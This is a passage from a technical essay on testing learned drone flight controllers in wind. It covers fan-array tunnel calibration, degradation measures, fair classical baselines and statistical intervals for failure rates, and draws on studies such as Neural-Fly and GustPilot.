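It is difficult to verify that a wind facility reproduces small eddies accurately. *Fine-scale characterization of urban atmospheric turbulence for reproduction in multi-fan wind facility* reports that earlier studies had reproduced the statistics and spectra of atmospheric turbulence, but only at a single point and with every fan following the same command. Differences in wind across a drone twist it, and a match at one point does not show that those differences are realistic.

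Folk created building wakes by standing plywood boxes in front of the fans. The frequency *f* at which vortices leave an obstacle is approximately

*f* = St · U / L

where U is the wind speed, L is the obstacle's width, and St is the Strouhal number, about 0.1 for these boxes. Behind a box 41 centimetres wide in a wind of about 4 m/s, Folk measured a frequency of 1.05 Hz. By the same formula, a 10-metre-wide building in an 8 m/s wind would have a frequency of only 0.08 Hz, or one cycle every 12 seconds. A small box therefore gives a full-size delivery drone much faster disturbances than a real building would.

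Folk instead treated a 57-gram quadrotor as a scale model of an air taxi with rotors about 32 times as wide. Wind speed must scale with the square root of size to keep the same balance between inertia and gravity, so 3 to 5 m/s in the laboratory represents 17 to 28 m/s at full scale. Also matching the effects of the air's viscosity would require an impossible laboratory wind of 160 m/s to represent 5 m/s at full scale. Folk argues that leaving these effects unmatched matters little for buildings, because air separates from their sharp corners at almost any speed, but this argument does not extend to the drone's small rotors.

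### Calibrating the flow

Testers need to map the wind in the flight space before flying, because the fan setting alone doesn't give the wind speed there. They measure the mean speed, direction and turbulence intensity at many points, then mark the region where these are close enough to the intended values. *Fan array wind tunnels* describes doing this at Caltech with hot-wire sensors and a multi-hole pitot probe. A hot wire's cooling shows rapid changes in speed, and the pressures at the probe's holes give both speed and direction. Folk swept a similar probe through the flight space while cameras tracked where each reading was taken.

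Instruments suited to strong winds can be inaccurate in light ones. The probe's stated error is 2 per cent of its full range. If that range is 20 m/s, the error is 0.4 m/s, which is 10 per cent of a 4 m/s wind and makes the calculated drag uncertain by about 20 per cent.

Folk made these sweeps after the flights, so they show the average flow but not the gust that hit the drone at a particular moment. The drone also carried a whisker-like wind sensor, but its readings were noisy, and Folk filtered out most changes faster than 0.5 Hz. That filtering would also have weakened the signal from the vortices behind the box. To match tracking errors to individual gusts, testers need a fast sensor close to the drone, recording on the same clock as the flight log.

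### GustPilot in fan wind

The GustPilot flights show why the wind at the drone matters more than the strength of the fans. Habel and colleagues measured up to 7 m/s from their fans but reported airspeeds of 1.8 to 3.5 m/s for the learned policy with the INDI controller. Given the drag area in their simulator, their 50-gram drone would have to lean about 10 degrees to hover in a 3.5 m/s wind and about 36 degrees in a 7 m/s wind.

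The training range needs the same care. Habel and colleagues varied the speed of the simulated jets at their source from 1 to 10 m/s. In their jet model, the speed falls by half within 20 centimetres. Half a metre away, a 10 m/s jet averages 2.9 m/s before the simulator adds turbulence and gusts.

Each controller made ten flights on each of four courses.

| Course | Completed with INDI | Completed with PID | Airspeed with INDI | Airspeed with PID |
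|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wind | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | – | – |
| Four fixed fans | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2.44 m/s | Not reported |
| One fan following the drone | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3.5 m/s | 1.67 m/s |
| Following fan and a moving gate | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.8 m/s | 1.32 m/s, in a slower extra run |

The published success rates, 94.6 per cent for INDI and 36.0 per cent for PID, average the completion rate with the share of gates the drone passed and the share it did not hit. INDI completed 39 of 40 flights and PID completed 15 of 40.

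The two controllers faced different winds because a person moved the fan by hand to follow the drone. On the third course, the drone's closest distance to the fan was 0.45 metres with INDI and 0.98 metres with PID. PID therefore did worse even though its recorded wind was weaker, but a drone that crashes early may never reach the strongest part of the jet.

Motion-capture cameras supplied the drone's position, and the policy ran on a separate computer. Habel and colleagues acknowledge that flying outside the laboratory would require onboard position estimates and that larger drones would need retuning and new tests.

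### Learned controllers outdoors

Eschmann and colleagues tested RAPTOR outdoors in a gusty wind of about 7 m/s and report no signs of instability. But for these flights, they don't give a tracking error, the number of flights, a comparison controller or how they measured the wind. Indoors, the typical error on a fast figure-of-eight was 0.17 to 0.29 metres, depending on the drone. The outdoor error could have been several times larger without the drone looking unstable. The flights show that the policy can fly in such wind, but not how much accuracy it loses.

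Bøhn and colleagues flew their fixed-wing drone on a calm day and again in a mean wind of about 12.5 m/s, 70 per cent of its cruising speed. This mean wind was within the range used to train the policy, which included steady winds of up to 15 m/s with added turbulence. The policy followed changes in the commanded angles about as well as the PID controller in ArduPlane, a widely used autopilot. However, it settled slightly away from the commanded angle, an error that had not appeared consistently in simulation. The autopilot's guidance loop could compensate for this and keep the aircraft on course.

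The comparison with PID was not quite fair because the aircraft suffered structural damage after the PID flights, and the team repaired it with a new wing and duct tape before testing the policy. The policy's success on the repaired aircraft suggests some robustness. The wind speed was the autopilot's estimate, with no independent measurement reported.

In *Model-Free versus Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Fixed-Wing UAV Attitude Control*, Olivares, Fournier and colleagues (2024) tested controllers in simulation, treating turbulence and gusts separately. They found that reinforcement learning's advantage over PID in wind was smaller than earlier work had suggested.

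The best-documented long field trial used balloons. Loon, an Alphabet subsidiary, flew them in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons steered by rising or sinking into winds that blew in different directions. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes how Loon introduced a learned controller in stages. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had helped build the older controller.

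The team trained the policy on tens of millions of simulated flight hours and added a safety layer around it. In July 2019 it flew one balloon over Peru with the learned controller and another nearby with the older one. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target. The team then flew a group of balloons over the Pacific for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, trying to keep each within 50 kilometres of a fixed point. The team chose a place where the older controller was known to do very well. The learned controller kept the balloons in range more often and used less power. Loon then adopted it for normal operations.

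We can infer little from these results about how a drone would handle gusts, because a balloon moves with the wind and its controller makes decisions over minutes. But drone testers can copy the method of flying a comparison aircraft in the same weather. They could fly two identical drones a safe distance apart, one with the learned controller and one with the baseline, and swap the controllers between flights. The drones would meet different gusts but similar average conditions.

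An anemometer at flight height, outside the rotors' wash, can record those conditions. If it stands 20 metres upwind in an 8 m/s wind, a gust reaches the drone about 2.5 seconds later and changes on the way. The readings are therefore more reliable for mean wind and turbulence intensity over several minutes than for individual gusts. The drift method of Coursey and colleagues needs no extra equipment, but it gives only an average from a different part of the flight.

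### Predicting tunnel results before flying

Testers can check a simulator by predicting wind tunnel results with it before the tunnel flights. If they adjust the simulator afterwards until it matches the results, the match is only weak evidence that it will be accurate in new winds.

Researchers first measure the drone's thrust and delays. Folk, for example, put a small quadrotor on a thrust stand and recorded thrust and rotor speed at supply voltages from 2.7 to 4.1 volts, which covered the battery's voltage range in flight. Bøhn and colleagues checked their aerodynamic model by adding rapid oscillations to the control surfaces in flight. The model differed most from the flight data in pitching moment, even though it included wind tunnel data.

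The testers then put the measured tunnel flow into the simulator and fly the learned controller and a classical baseline. For each wind, they write down the predicted lean angle, thrust, tracking error and number of failures, with a range for each. They also decide in advance how large a prediction error would count against the simulator. A 90 per cent prediction range should contain about 90 per cent of the real results. If it contains nearly all of them, the range may be too wide to be useful.

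Suppose the simulator predicts that the 2.59 kg quadrotor discussed earlier will lean 7.5 degrees in a 12 m/s wind, but in the tunnel it leans 10 degrees. If the wind measurement is right, the real drag is about 34 per cent higher than the model's. The strongest steady wind in which the drone can hover at a 35-degree lean then falls from about 28 to 24 m/s. A simulation with the original drag would overestimate this physical limit for every controller.

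If the predictions are wrong for both controllers, the likely causes are the drag, motor or wind model. If they are wrong only for the learned controller, the testers should first look for delays or inputs that the simulator represents badly. After correcting the simulator, they need to predict results for tunnel winds they did not use to correct it.

### Moving from one setting to the next

Each move should depend on evidence from the setting before. The steps below apply to a small multirotor.

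| Next step | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|
| Wind tests in simulation | Measured thrust, drag and delays, and a simulator that reproduces calm flights |
| Calm indoor flights | Simulated success with longer delays and noisier sensors than expected, and a tested way to switch controllers |
| Steady fan wind | Calm flight errors within the predicted range, and a map of the tunnel flow |
| Fan gusts and shear | Correct predictions of lean, thrust and error in steady wind |
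| Light outdoor wind | Correct predictions in gusts, and indoor flights using the same position estimator as outdoors |
| Stronger outdoor wind | Errors and spare thrust as predicted at the previous wind speed, with a wind sensor beside the flight area |

If a prediction fails, the testers return to the previous setting to find the cause. They should keep a proven controller ready throughout. In the flights by Bøhn and colleagues, the pilot could switch to the standard autopilot or manual control at any time, and used the learned controller only after takeoff and before landing.

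Wind tunnel tests can be skipped if the drone is too large for the tunnel, but the first outdoor flights then have to replace them. These flights should start in lighter wind and move to stronger wind in smaller steps, because the simulator's drag and delay models will have been tested less.

### Outdoor success in moderate wind

A successful outdoor flight in a 7 m/s wind does not show that the drone can handle 12 m/s. The 2.59 kg quadrotor leans only about 2.6 degrees to hover at 7 m/s, and the drag is about a third of what it would be at 12 m/s. A policy that is unstable or has little thrust to spare may therefore complete the flight without revealing the problem.

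Ten outdoor flights without a failure on one afternoon do not establish the wind speed at which the controller fails, which could be just above that day's wind or far beyond it. Without a baseline flight, they also do not show whether the learned controller helped, because a classical controller might have flown just as well. All ten flights share the same weather and open terrain, so they reveal little about how the controller would perform in the air beside a building.

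Outdoor flight records tend to overrepresent mild conditions, because crews cancel flights when the forecast looks dangerous. A log of hundreds of successful flights may contain only a few minutes near the operating limit. To judge such a log, readers need the flight time at each measured wind speed, including time from flights that the pilot cut short or finished with another controller.

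## Measuring degradation and comparing controllers

Researchers fly each controller in increasingly strong wind and record its errors, failures and motor commands at each wind speed. A degradation curve, presented as a plot or table, shows these results against wind speed and marks where the training range ends. Abstracts often reduce the curve to one percentage, but which controller ranks first can depend on the measure used.

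### Eight measures

In the table below, E(w) is a controller's tracking error in wind w, and E(0) is its error on the same task in calm air.

| Measure | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Error at a given wind | E(w) | How accurately does the drone fly in this wind? |
| Added error | E(w) − E(0) | How much accuracy does the wind cost? |
| Ratio to calm air | E(w) / E(0) | By what factor does the error grow? |
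| Worst-case or high-percentile error | The largest error, or the error exceeded only 1% of the time | How far does the drone stray at its worst? |
| Failure rate | Failed flights / all flights in wind w | How often does a flight go wrong? |
| Failure boundary | The wind at which the failure rate passes a threshold fixed in advance | When do failures become too frequent? |
| Remaining control authority | 1 − (force in use / greatest available force) | How close is the aircraft to its physical limit? |
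| Improvement over a baseline | 1 − E_learned(w) / E_baseline(w) | How much better is it than the alternative? |

The usual error measure is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared distance between the commanded and flown positions. Kunapuli and colleagues warn that it depends on how far from its path the drone starts and how long the flight lasts. Suppose a drone starts 1 metre off its path, closes most of the gap within a second and settles at 5 cm. Its RMSE is about 24 cm over a 5-second flight and 8 cm over a 60-second one. Testers can avoid this by leaving the first seconds out of the score, or by scoring them separately if recovery matters.

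An average can also hide a short, dangerous excursion. If a drone stays within 20 cm of its path for 59 seconds and strays 3 metres for one second, its RMSE is at most about 44 cm. The 95th percentile is at most 20 cm, because the excursion takes up less than 2 per cent of the flight. Only the maximum or the 99th percentile would show the excursion.

Testers also need a rule for how failed flights count toward average error. In Huang's tests, the PID controller with borrowed gains had an RMSE of 0.87 m in every kind of wind. Those flights ended during the initial climb, so the figure mainly reflects how far below its hover point the drone started. Leaving out crashed flights can make the average error fall as the wind rises, because only the best flights remain. Testers should therefore report both the error of completed flights and the failure rate.

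The failure rate alone gives little warning. When Zhang and colleagues raised the gusts to 5 m/s, errors grew but no flight failed. The share of time a motor spends at its limit also gives little warning, because it stays at zero until the motor reaches that limit. Remaining control authority falls earlier. The 2.59 kg quadrotor from earlier sections has about 81 per cent of its sideways force left when it hovers in a 12 m/s wind, and about 48 per cent at 20 m/s.

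For a real flight, the tester should calculate the remaining authority from the peaks of each motor's commands, because average thrust does not show rapid corrections, which can differ greatly between controllers. In Huang's tests, the learned policies' thrust commands had about ten times as much power at 10 Hz as the geometric controller's.

A drone can also have too little time to react, even when it has plenty of thrust left. Zhang and colleagues measure this by increasing the delay in a controller's commands until the drone strays too far from its path. On a circular path, their geometric controller remained stable with a delay of 0.06 seconds and became unstable at 0.07 seconds. Repeating this test at several wind speeds would show whether stronger wind reduces the delay a controller can tolerate.

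A controller has to hold the aircraft's heading as well as its position. In undisturbed air, a learned adaptive controller tested by Zhang and colleagues had a position error of 4.6 cm, about the same as the other controllers, but its heading was off by 14 degrees, while theirs were off by less than one. For a camera 2 metres from a bridge, a 14-degree error shifts the centre of the picture by half a metre.

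*Control of Fully Actuated Aerial Vehicles* (2026) has a similar example with wind, comparing a geometric controller with INDI, the inner controller that did better in the GustPilot flights. In a gust from a fan, the two followed waypoints about equally well, but the geometric controller let the aircraft tilt and oscillate more, a difference that position errors alone would not have shown. In a separate hovering test with a constant load, the average height error was 23.8 cm with the geometric controller and 0.3 cm with INDI.

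### Neural-Fly in winds beyond its training

In 2022, O'Connell and colleagues tested six controllers in the same five winds in a wind tunnel, which makes their study a good worked example. The drone weighed 2.6 kg and flew an upright figure of eight, 2.5 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall, once every 6.28 seconds. Neural-Fly's training data came from steady winds of up to 6.1 m/s, so the test winds of 8.5 and 12.1 m/s were outside its training range.

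Two of the other controllers estimate the wind force in flight without training data. INDI calculates it from measured acceleration, and L1 adaptive control from the difference between the drone's predicted and measured motion. Both then filter the estimate to remove noise, which delays it slightly. A third controller relies on a slow integral term.

The team also flew two variants of Neural-Fly. One used force patterns learned from a different, lighter drone. The other kept the method for adapting in flight but had no learned patterns. The table gives RMS errors in centimetres.

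| Controller | Calm air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Added error, calm to 12.1 m/s | Ratio, 12.1 m/s to calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-Fly | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Neural-Fly, patterns from another drone | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Neural-Fly, no learned patterns | 5.4 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| INDI | 7.3 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.6 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 |
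| Integral term | 11.9 | 10.7 | 16.3 | 23.9 | 12.0 | 2.0 |

Neural-Fly was the most accurate controller in every wind, including those beyond its training. INDI's error increased least, in both absolute and relative terms. Neural-Fly's lead over INDI shrank from 4.1 cm in calm air to 1.3 cm at 12.1 m/s.

The ratio ranks Neural-Fly fifth out of six, behind the integral controller, even though the integral controller's error at 12.1 m/s was two and a half times as large. Neural-Fly's ratio is high mainly because its calm-air error is small. A developer could improve a controller's ratio by making it fly worse in calm air.

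Added error is less misleading, but it also depends on the calm result. INDI's error was lower at 4.2 m/s than in calm air, so its relatively poor calm flight makes its degradation look smaller. Between 4.2 and 12.1 m/s, INDI's error rose by 4.3 cm and Neural-Fly's by 5.4 cm, a much smaller difference than when both are measured from calm air.

O'Connell and colleagues report that Neural-Fly's force predictions fit less well in stronger winds, as expected outside its training range, whereas INDI has no training range. If both controllers' errors kept growing at their rates between 8.5 and 12.1 m/s, INDI would become more accurate than Neural-Fly at about 15 m/s. This estimate is rough because it extends a line through only two points, and the wind tunnel could not reach that speed.

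Neural-Fly's advantage over the variant without learned patterns grew from 2.2 cm in calm air to 3.3 cm at 12.1 m/s, so the learned patterns still helped even as its lead over INDI shrank. This comparison isolates the effect of learning better than the one with INDI, because Neural-Fly and the variant adapt in the same way. The comparison with INDI is more useful for choosing between the two complete systems.

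The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 35 per cent over INDI, obscures this trend. It matches the average reduction in mean error across the five test winds, but the individual reductions range from 54 per cent in calm air to 14 per cent in the strongest wind, 12.1 m/s.

### Rankings in a varying wind

In the remaining test, the wind rose and fell between 6.1 and 10.9 m/s around the same 8.5 m/s mean. The table compares the RMS errors in centimetres.

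| Controller | Steady 8.5 m/s | Varying around 8.5 m/s | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-Fly | 5.8 | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| Neural-Fly, patterns from another drone | 6.2 | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| Neural-Fly, no learned patterns | 7.5 | 12.7 | 5.2 |
| INDI | 8.5 | 11.1 | 2.6 |
| L1 adaptive control | 12.1 | 13.0 | 0.9 |
| Integral term | 16.3 | 31.2 | 14.9 |

Neural-Fly still ranked first, but INDI overtook the Neural-Fly variant without learned patterns. The ranking by degradation changed more. L1 adaptive control had lost the most accuracy when steady wind grew stronger, but it lost the least when the wind began to vary. A claim that one controller "degrades less in wind" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the wind changed.

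Even the choice of average can change how controllers rank. L1 adaptive control had a lower mean error than the variant without learned patterns, 11.6 cm against 12.1 cm, but a higher RMS error. It was closer to its path on average but had larger deviations, which RMS weights more heavily.

In the test behind these rankings, the wind completed one cycle every 6.28 seconds, exactly the time the drone took to fly one lap, so the drone met the same part of the gust at the same point of the figure of eight on all six laps. Unless the team started the fans and the laps together, that alignment also differed between controllers. A gust period that does not match the lap time would spread the gusts over the whole path and make the comparison fairer.

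### Later claims about unfamiliar conditions

The wind speed a controller was tested in and its error at that speed are more useful than how many times its training wind it can handle. *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports successful flight in winds of up to 10 m/s, five times the strongest wind in training. Neural-Fly flew in stronger wind, 12.1 m/s, but that was only twice its training maximum. The newer controller's multiple is higher because its training wind was so light.

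*A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (2024) measures degradation as the percentage increase in error relative to normal conditions. When the aircraft's properties moved far from their usual values, the learned controller's error grew by 37.0 per cent, while that of a PID controller with L1 adaptation grew by 483.7 per cent. These figures concern changes to the aircraft, so they are not evidence about wind. The errors also need to be reported in metres, because a controller that starts with a large error can have a small percentage increase.

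### Improvement over a baseline that is getting worse

Tasim and Sun's July 2026 study, *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, shows how a degrading baseline can affect an improvement percentage. Their learned policy receives a wind estimate and adds corrections to a PD controller. The baseline is the same PD controller without the corrections. All flights are simulated, and the table gives average RMSE in level flight.

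| Reference wind | PD baseline | Learned controller | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.65 m | 0.51 m | 22% |
| 6 m/s | 0.75 m | 0.53 m | 29% |
| 8 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.59 m | 38% |
| 10 m/s | 1.48 m | 0.76 m | 49% |
| 12 m/s | 2.74 m | 1.03 m | 62% |
| 13–15 m/s, beyond training | 5.19 m | 1.30 m | 75% |

The percentage improvement over the baseline more than tripled because, relative to their values at 4 m/s, the baseline's error grew eightfold while the learned controller's grew to two and a half times. Tasim and Sun describe the learned controller's performance beyond the training range as graceful degradation and attribute the larger improvement largely to the baseline's collapse. A reader who saw only the last column could still conclude that the learned controller flies best in strong wind.

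The overall improvement of 48 per cent also depends on the averaging method. Tasim and Sun average the errors before comparing them, which gives the windiest flights the most weight. The 12 m/s flights account for more than half of the total reduction in error. Averaging the five percentage improvements within the training range instead gives 40 per cent.

Percentages can also mislead when they show how much one component contributed to an improvement. To measure the wind estimate's contribution, Tasim and Sun set it to zero and flew the same policy again. In level flight, the estimate accounted for 38 per cent of the improvement at 4 m/s, 66 per cent at 8 m/s and 38 per cent at 12 m/s. Its share fell between 8 and 12 m/s even though the error it removed grew from 24 to 65 cm. In their climbing flights, its share rose steadily from little to about half.

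Setting the wind estimate to zero may exaggerate how useful the estimate is. The policy had learned to rely on this input, and a zero falsely indicates calm air. A policy trained without a wind estimate might perform better than this one does with a false reading.

### Checking why the baseline collapsed

Tasim and Sun attribute the baseline's collapse to its 35-degree limit on commanded lean. They say the error grows without bound once the wind is too strong for that lean to counter.

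The force balance only partly supports this. The hovering quadrotor reaches that limit at about 28 m/s, but the simulator caps the horizontal wind at 20 m/s. The paper describes the cap in one place as a limit on the mean wind and in another as cutting off the strongest gusts. If the cap applies to gusts, the wind alone cannot push a hovering quadrotor to its limit in this simulator.

In a 20 m/s wind, a drone needs more than 35 degrees of lean to fly upwind faster than about 8 m/s over the ground. If it is limited to 35 degrees and its path calls for 10 m/s, it falls behind by about 2 metres every second and is 50 metres behind after 25 seconds. The worst baseline flight had an RMSE of 47 metres, on a back-and-forth survey pattern with long straight legs. Tasim and Sun's explanation is therefore plausible for that pattern if the upwind legs were fast and long enough, but it does not apply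 to strong wind in general.

The missing integral term explains a smaller part of the error. With the baseline's position gain of 5, the steady downwind offset in a 20 m/s wind is 0.7 metres if the gain sets an acceleration, or 1.9 metres if it sets a force. An integral term would remove this offset, but it could not help a drone already at its lean limit. It might also slow recovery by continuing to build up a correction that the drone could not carry out.

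A few extreme flights also raise the baseline's average error considerably. At a turbulence intensity of 10 per cent beyond the training range, its mean error was 4.40 metres and its median 2.18 metres. On the survey pattern, the average error was 13.96 metres with the baseline and 1.70 metres with the learned controller. If the 90 flights were divided evenly among the five patterns, leaving out the survey pattern would reduce the improvement from 75 per cent to about 60 per cent.

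The lean limit also makes the comparison unequal, because it restricts the PD controller's command but not the torque the policy adds afterwards. That torque can reach 5 newton-metres, which could hold the drone about 30 degrees beyond the commanded lean if the published attitude gain is in newton-metres. Some of the learned controller's advantage may therefore come from being able to lean further.

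Two more simulations would help to separate these causes. In one, the PD controller would have a lean limit of 50 degrees, which requires thrust of 1.56 times the drone's weight and lets it oppose about 36 m/s of relative wind. In the other, it would use the policy's wind estimate to calculate the drag and lean in advance to oppose it. The estimate is typically off by about 1 m/s at any moment, so in a 19 m/s wind the calculated drag would be within roughly 11 per cent of the steady drag. If the improved PD controller performed nearly as well as the policy, most of the benefit would come from knowing the wind, which a simple control law could also use.

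### Three unequal advantages

Kunapuli and colleagues found that earlier studies had often given learned controllers advantages that their classical rivals lacked. They identify three:

- **Objective.** The training algorithm optimises the policy for a precise score, while an engineer tunes the classical controller by hand until it seems good enough.
- **Practice.** The policy trains on the kind of path used in the test, while the engineer tunes the classical controller for hovering.
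- **Preview.** The policy sees the next part of the path, while the classical controller reacts only to the present target or uses an incomplete form of this information.

To remove these differences, the team tuned a geometric controller automatically, using the same reward function and paths as the policy. The simulated aircraft is a quadrotor with a rigid arm whose tip must follow a curved path. Both controllers received the next ten points of the path. The table shows how far ahead the policy appears when the geometric controller lacks one of these advantages. The policy's RMSE is 0.117 m in every comparison.

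| Preparation of the geometric controller | Its RMSE | Apparent advantage of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tuning on the test task, with preview | 0.136 m | 14% |
| Automatic tuning on hovering, with preview | 0.153 m | 24% |
| Hand tuning on the test task, with preview | 0.167 m | 30% |
| Automatic tuning on the test task, no preview | 0.318 m | 63% |
| Automatic tuning on the test task, integral term instead of preview | 0.350 m | 67% |

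The same policy's advantage is thus 14 or 67 per cent, depending on the controller it is compared with. Preview matters most. When neither controller has it, the policy's error rises to 0.406 m and the geometric controller performs better.

These simulations contain no wind, so the exact percentages do not apply to windy flights. The poor result for the integral term does not apply either, because still air leaves little steady offset for it to remove. In a wind test, a wind estimate is the equivalent of preview, and a controller that has one should not be compared with a baseline that lacks one.

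With equal preparation, the policy recovered faster from a large initial error, while the geometric controller settled closer to its path. In a ball-catching task that allowed 0.79 seconds, the policy caught 65 per cent of the balls and the geometric controller 30 per cent. With 1.99 seconds, both caught nearly all of them. In wind tests, one controller may similarly recover better from a gust while the other holds its position better in steady wind, and a single RMSE would not show that difference.

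### A rule for a fair baseline

A fair baseline has everything the learned controller has except the learned part. In a wind test, both controllers should use the same aircraft, tilt and thrust limits, sensors, state estimates, and command rate. The baseline should be tuned for the same score, in the same training winds, and with comparable effort. Its classical design should also suit the task, so in steady wind it needs an integral term or some other way to cancel a constant force. Both controllers then fly in winds that were not used to train or tune either one.

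A classical controller may not benefit from the same data as a learned policy. Kunapuli and colleagues tuned a geometric controller and trained a policy on simulated aircraft whose mass, inertia and thrust varied by up to 40 per cent, then tested both with 20 per cent variation. Compared with tuning and training on a single aircraft, this reduced the policy's error from 0.124 to 0.113 m but raised the geometric controller's from 0.163 to 0.216 m. The geometric controller's eight gains cannot fit many different aircraft at once. Testers should therefore tune the baseline in several ways and keep the best version, choosing it in winds they will not use for the final comparison.

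Neural-Fly's comparison follows much of this rule. All six controllers used the same drone, attitude controller, and proportional and derivative gains. O'Connell and colleagues tuned each method's adaptation separately by hand, raising it until the drone overshot, jittered or oscillated. They did this tuning on a one-metre step rather than the figure of eight. INDI's best earlier results used 500 control updates a second and sensors on the motors, whereas the position controllers in these flights ran 50 times a second without such sensors. The comparison is therefore a fair guide to INDI's performance on ordinary hardware, but not to its best performance.

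A drone's factory controller is a common baseline because it is already installed. Habel and colleagues used their small quadrotor's default PID controller as the baseline for INDI in their fan tests. Nothing suggests that the manufacturer tuned the default for strong fan wind, so some of INDI's large advantage may reflect tuning.

Testing the factory controller with its factory settings is still useful because it helps operators who already use it decide whether to replace it. However, that comparison cannot establish that learning caused the improvement. A study that makes both claims needs a second baseline that isolates the effect of learning, and both baselines should be clearly labelled.

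### A minimum set of measures

For each test wind, and for both the learned controller and the baseline, testers should publish four figures:

- the RMSE of completed flights, after the drone has settled
- the 99th-percentile or largest error
- the number of failed flights and the total number of flights
- the smallest remaining control authority

The test winds should include calm air, and the table should mark where the training range ends. Readers can then calculate the added error, the ratio of error in wind to error in calm air, and the improvement. They can also find the failure boundary if the tests went far enough. If a paper gives only a 75 per cent improvement, readers cannot work out the controller's error in metres.

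Ten controllers are easier to compare by a single score than by a full set of results, but whoever designs the score has to decide in advance how much each wind matters and how many centimetres of accuracy are worth one crash. A delivery company and a bridge inspector would choose different weights. An average over all winds also lets good results on calm days make up for failures in strong wind, so it doesn't help someone who has to fly in strong wind.

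If a task requires one number, the most useful is the strongest wind in which the drone still meets that task's limits. The tester can compare this number directly with a forecast after converting it to the forecast height. The tester has to set the task's error limit first, because it can change the result. If the task allows an RMS error of 10 cm, interpolating between the steady-wind results of O'Connell and colleagues gives a maximum wind of about 7 m/s for L1 adaptive control and 11 m/s for INDI, while Neural-Fly still passes at 12.1 m/s. If the task allows 12 cm, INDI also passes at 12.1 m/s, so the score no longer distinguishes it from Neural-Fly. If the task allows only 5 cm, INDI fails even in calm air, and Neural-Fly's maximum is about 6.6 m/s, barely above the strongest wind in its training.

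## How many flights a claim needs

A controller that fails on average in one flight out of 20 will complete a 20-flight test without a failure about a third of the time. Before comparing failure rates or setting an operating limit from them, a tester needs to know which true rates could plausibly have produced the results.

### Intervals for a failure rate

The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives that range. Suppose a controller fails in *x* of *n* flights. The upper limit is the true rate at which *x* or fewer failures would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which *x* or more would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. Together they make a 95 per cent interval. *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) gives the limits in a form that a spreadsheet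 can calculate:

lower = B⁻¹(0.025; *x*, *n* − *x* + 1)

upper = B⁻¹(0.975; *x* + 1, *n* − *x*)

B⁻¹(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the *q*-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. With no failures, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*).

| Failures | Flights | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 0–7.1% |
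| 7 | 50 | 14% | 5.8–27% |
| 5 | 43 | 12% | 3.9–25% |
| 2 | 7 | 29% | 3.7–71% |

The last two rows show the MonoRace networks described earlier, the most reliable one and the one that won the time trial. The winner's interval contains the other's, so we cannot tell from these flights which network is more reliable.

A common shortcut is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of flights. Huang uses it to judge differences between crash rates, and calculates it as about 4 percentage points for a 10 per cent crash rate in 50 flights. If there are no crashes, the formula gives zero even though the true rate is still uncertain. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends exact intervals or the similar Wilson interval for rates near 0 or 100 per cent.

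Two controllers can differ even if their intervals overlap slightly. The intervals for 0 and 7 crashes in 50 flights overlap between 5.8 and 7.1 per cent. But if both controllers had the same true crash rate, one of them would have all seven crashes only about 1 per cent of the time. Comparing the two rates directly is therefore more sensitive than checking whether the intervals overlap.

### Showing that failures are rare

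To show that a failure rate is below some limit *p*, a tester needs only an upper bound. A one-sided 95 per cent bound puts the whole 5 per cent risk of error on that side, so 50 flights without a failure give an upper bound of 5.8 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent for a two-sided interval. The tester needs *n* flights without a failure, where *n* is the smallest whole number for which (1 − *p*)^*n* is at most 0.05, or roughly 3/*p*.

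| Claim, with 95% confidence | Flights if none fails | Flights if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The tester has to choose a column before flying. Suppose a team plans 299 flights but extends the test to 473 if it has one crash. A controller that fails on 1 per cent of flights would then have a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, instead of 5 per cent.

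These numbers apply to each wind condition separately. A team that wants to show a failure rate below 1 per cent at 6, 9 and 12 m/s needs 299 flights without a failure at each speed. Few teams can make that many real flights, so claims about rare failures usually depend on simulation, and therefore on how well the simulator matches the aircraft.

### Flights that share a network, a wind record or a day

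All these calculations assume independent flights, meaning that if you know the overall failure rate, one flight's result doesn't help you predict the next. Huang's 50 flights per test condition came from only five training runs. If one run produced a poor policy, its ten flights will tend to fail together. Huang partly allows for this by comparing training winds only when their averages differ by more than the spread between runs.

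Flights can also share a wind recording, which exposes them to the same gusts. Outdoor flights on the same day share the weather, the battery set and the sensor calibration. Making a flight longer adds little evidence either, since *Physical AI* counts even a 1,000-step episode as a single trial.

A standard formula estimates how many independent flights a grouped test is worth:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

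Here *m* is the number of flights in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 60 flights are equivalent to about 21 independent flights if they are spread over 6 days, and to 50 if they are spread over 30 days.

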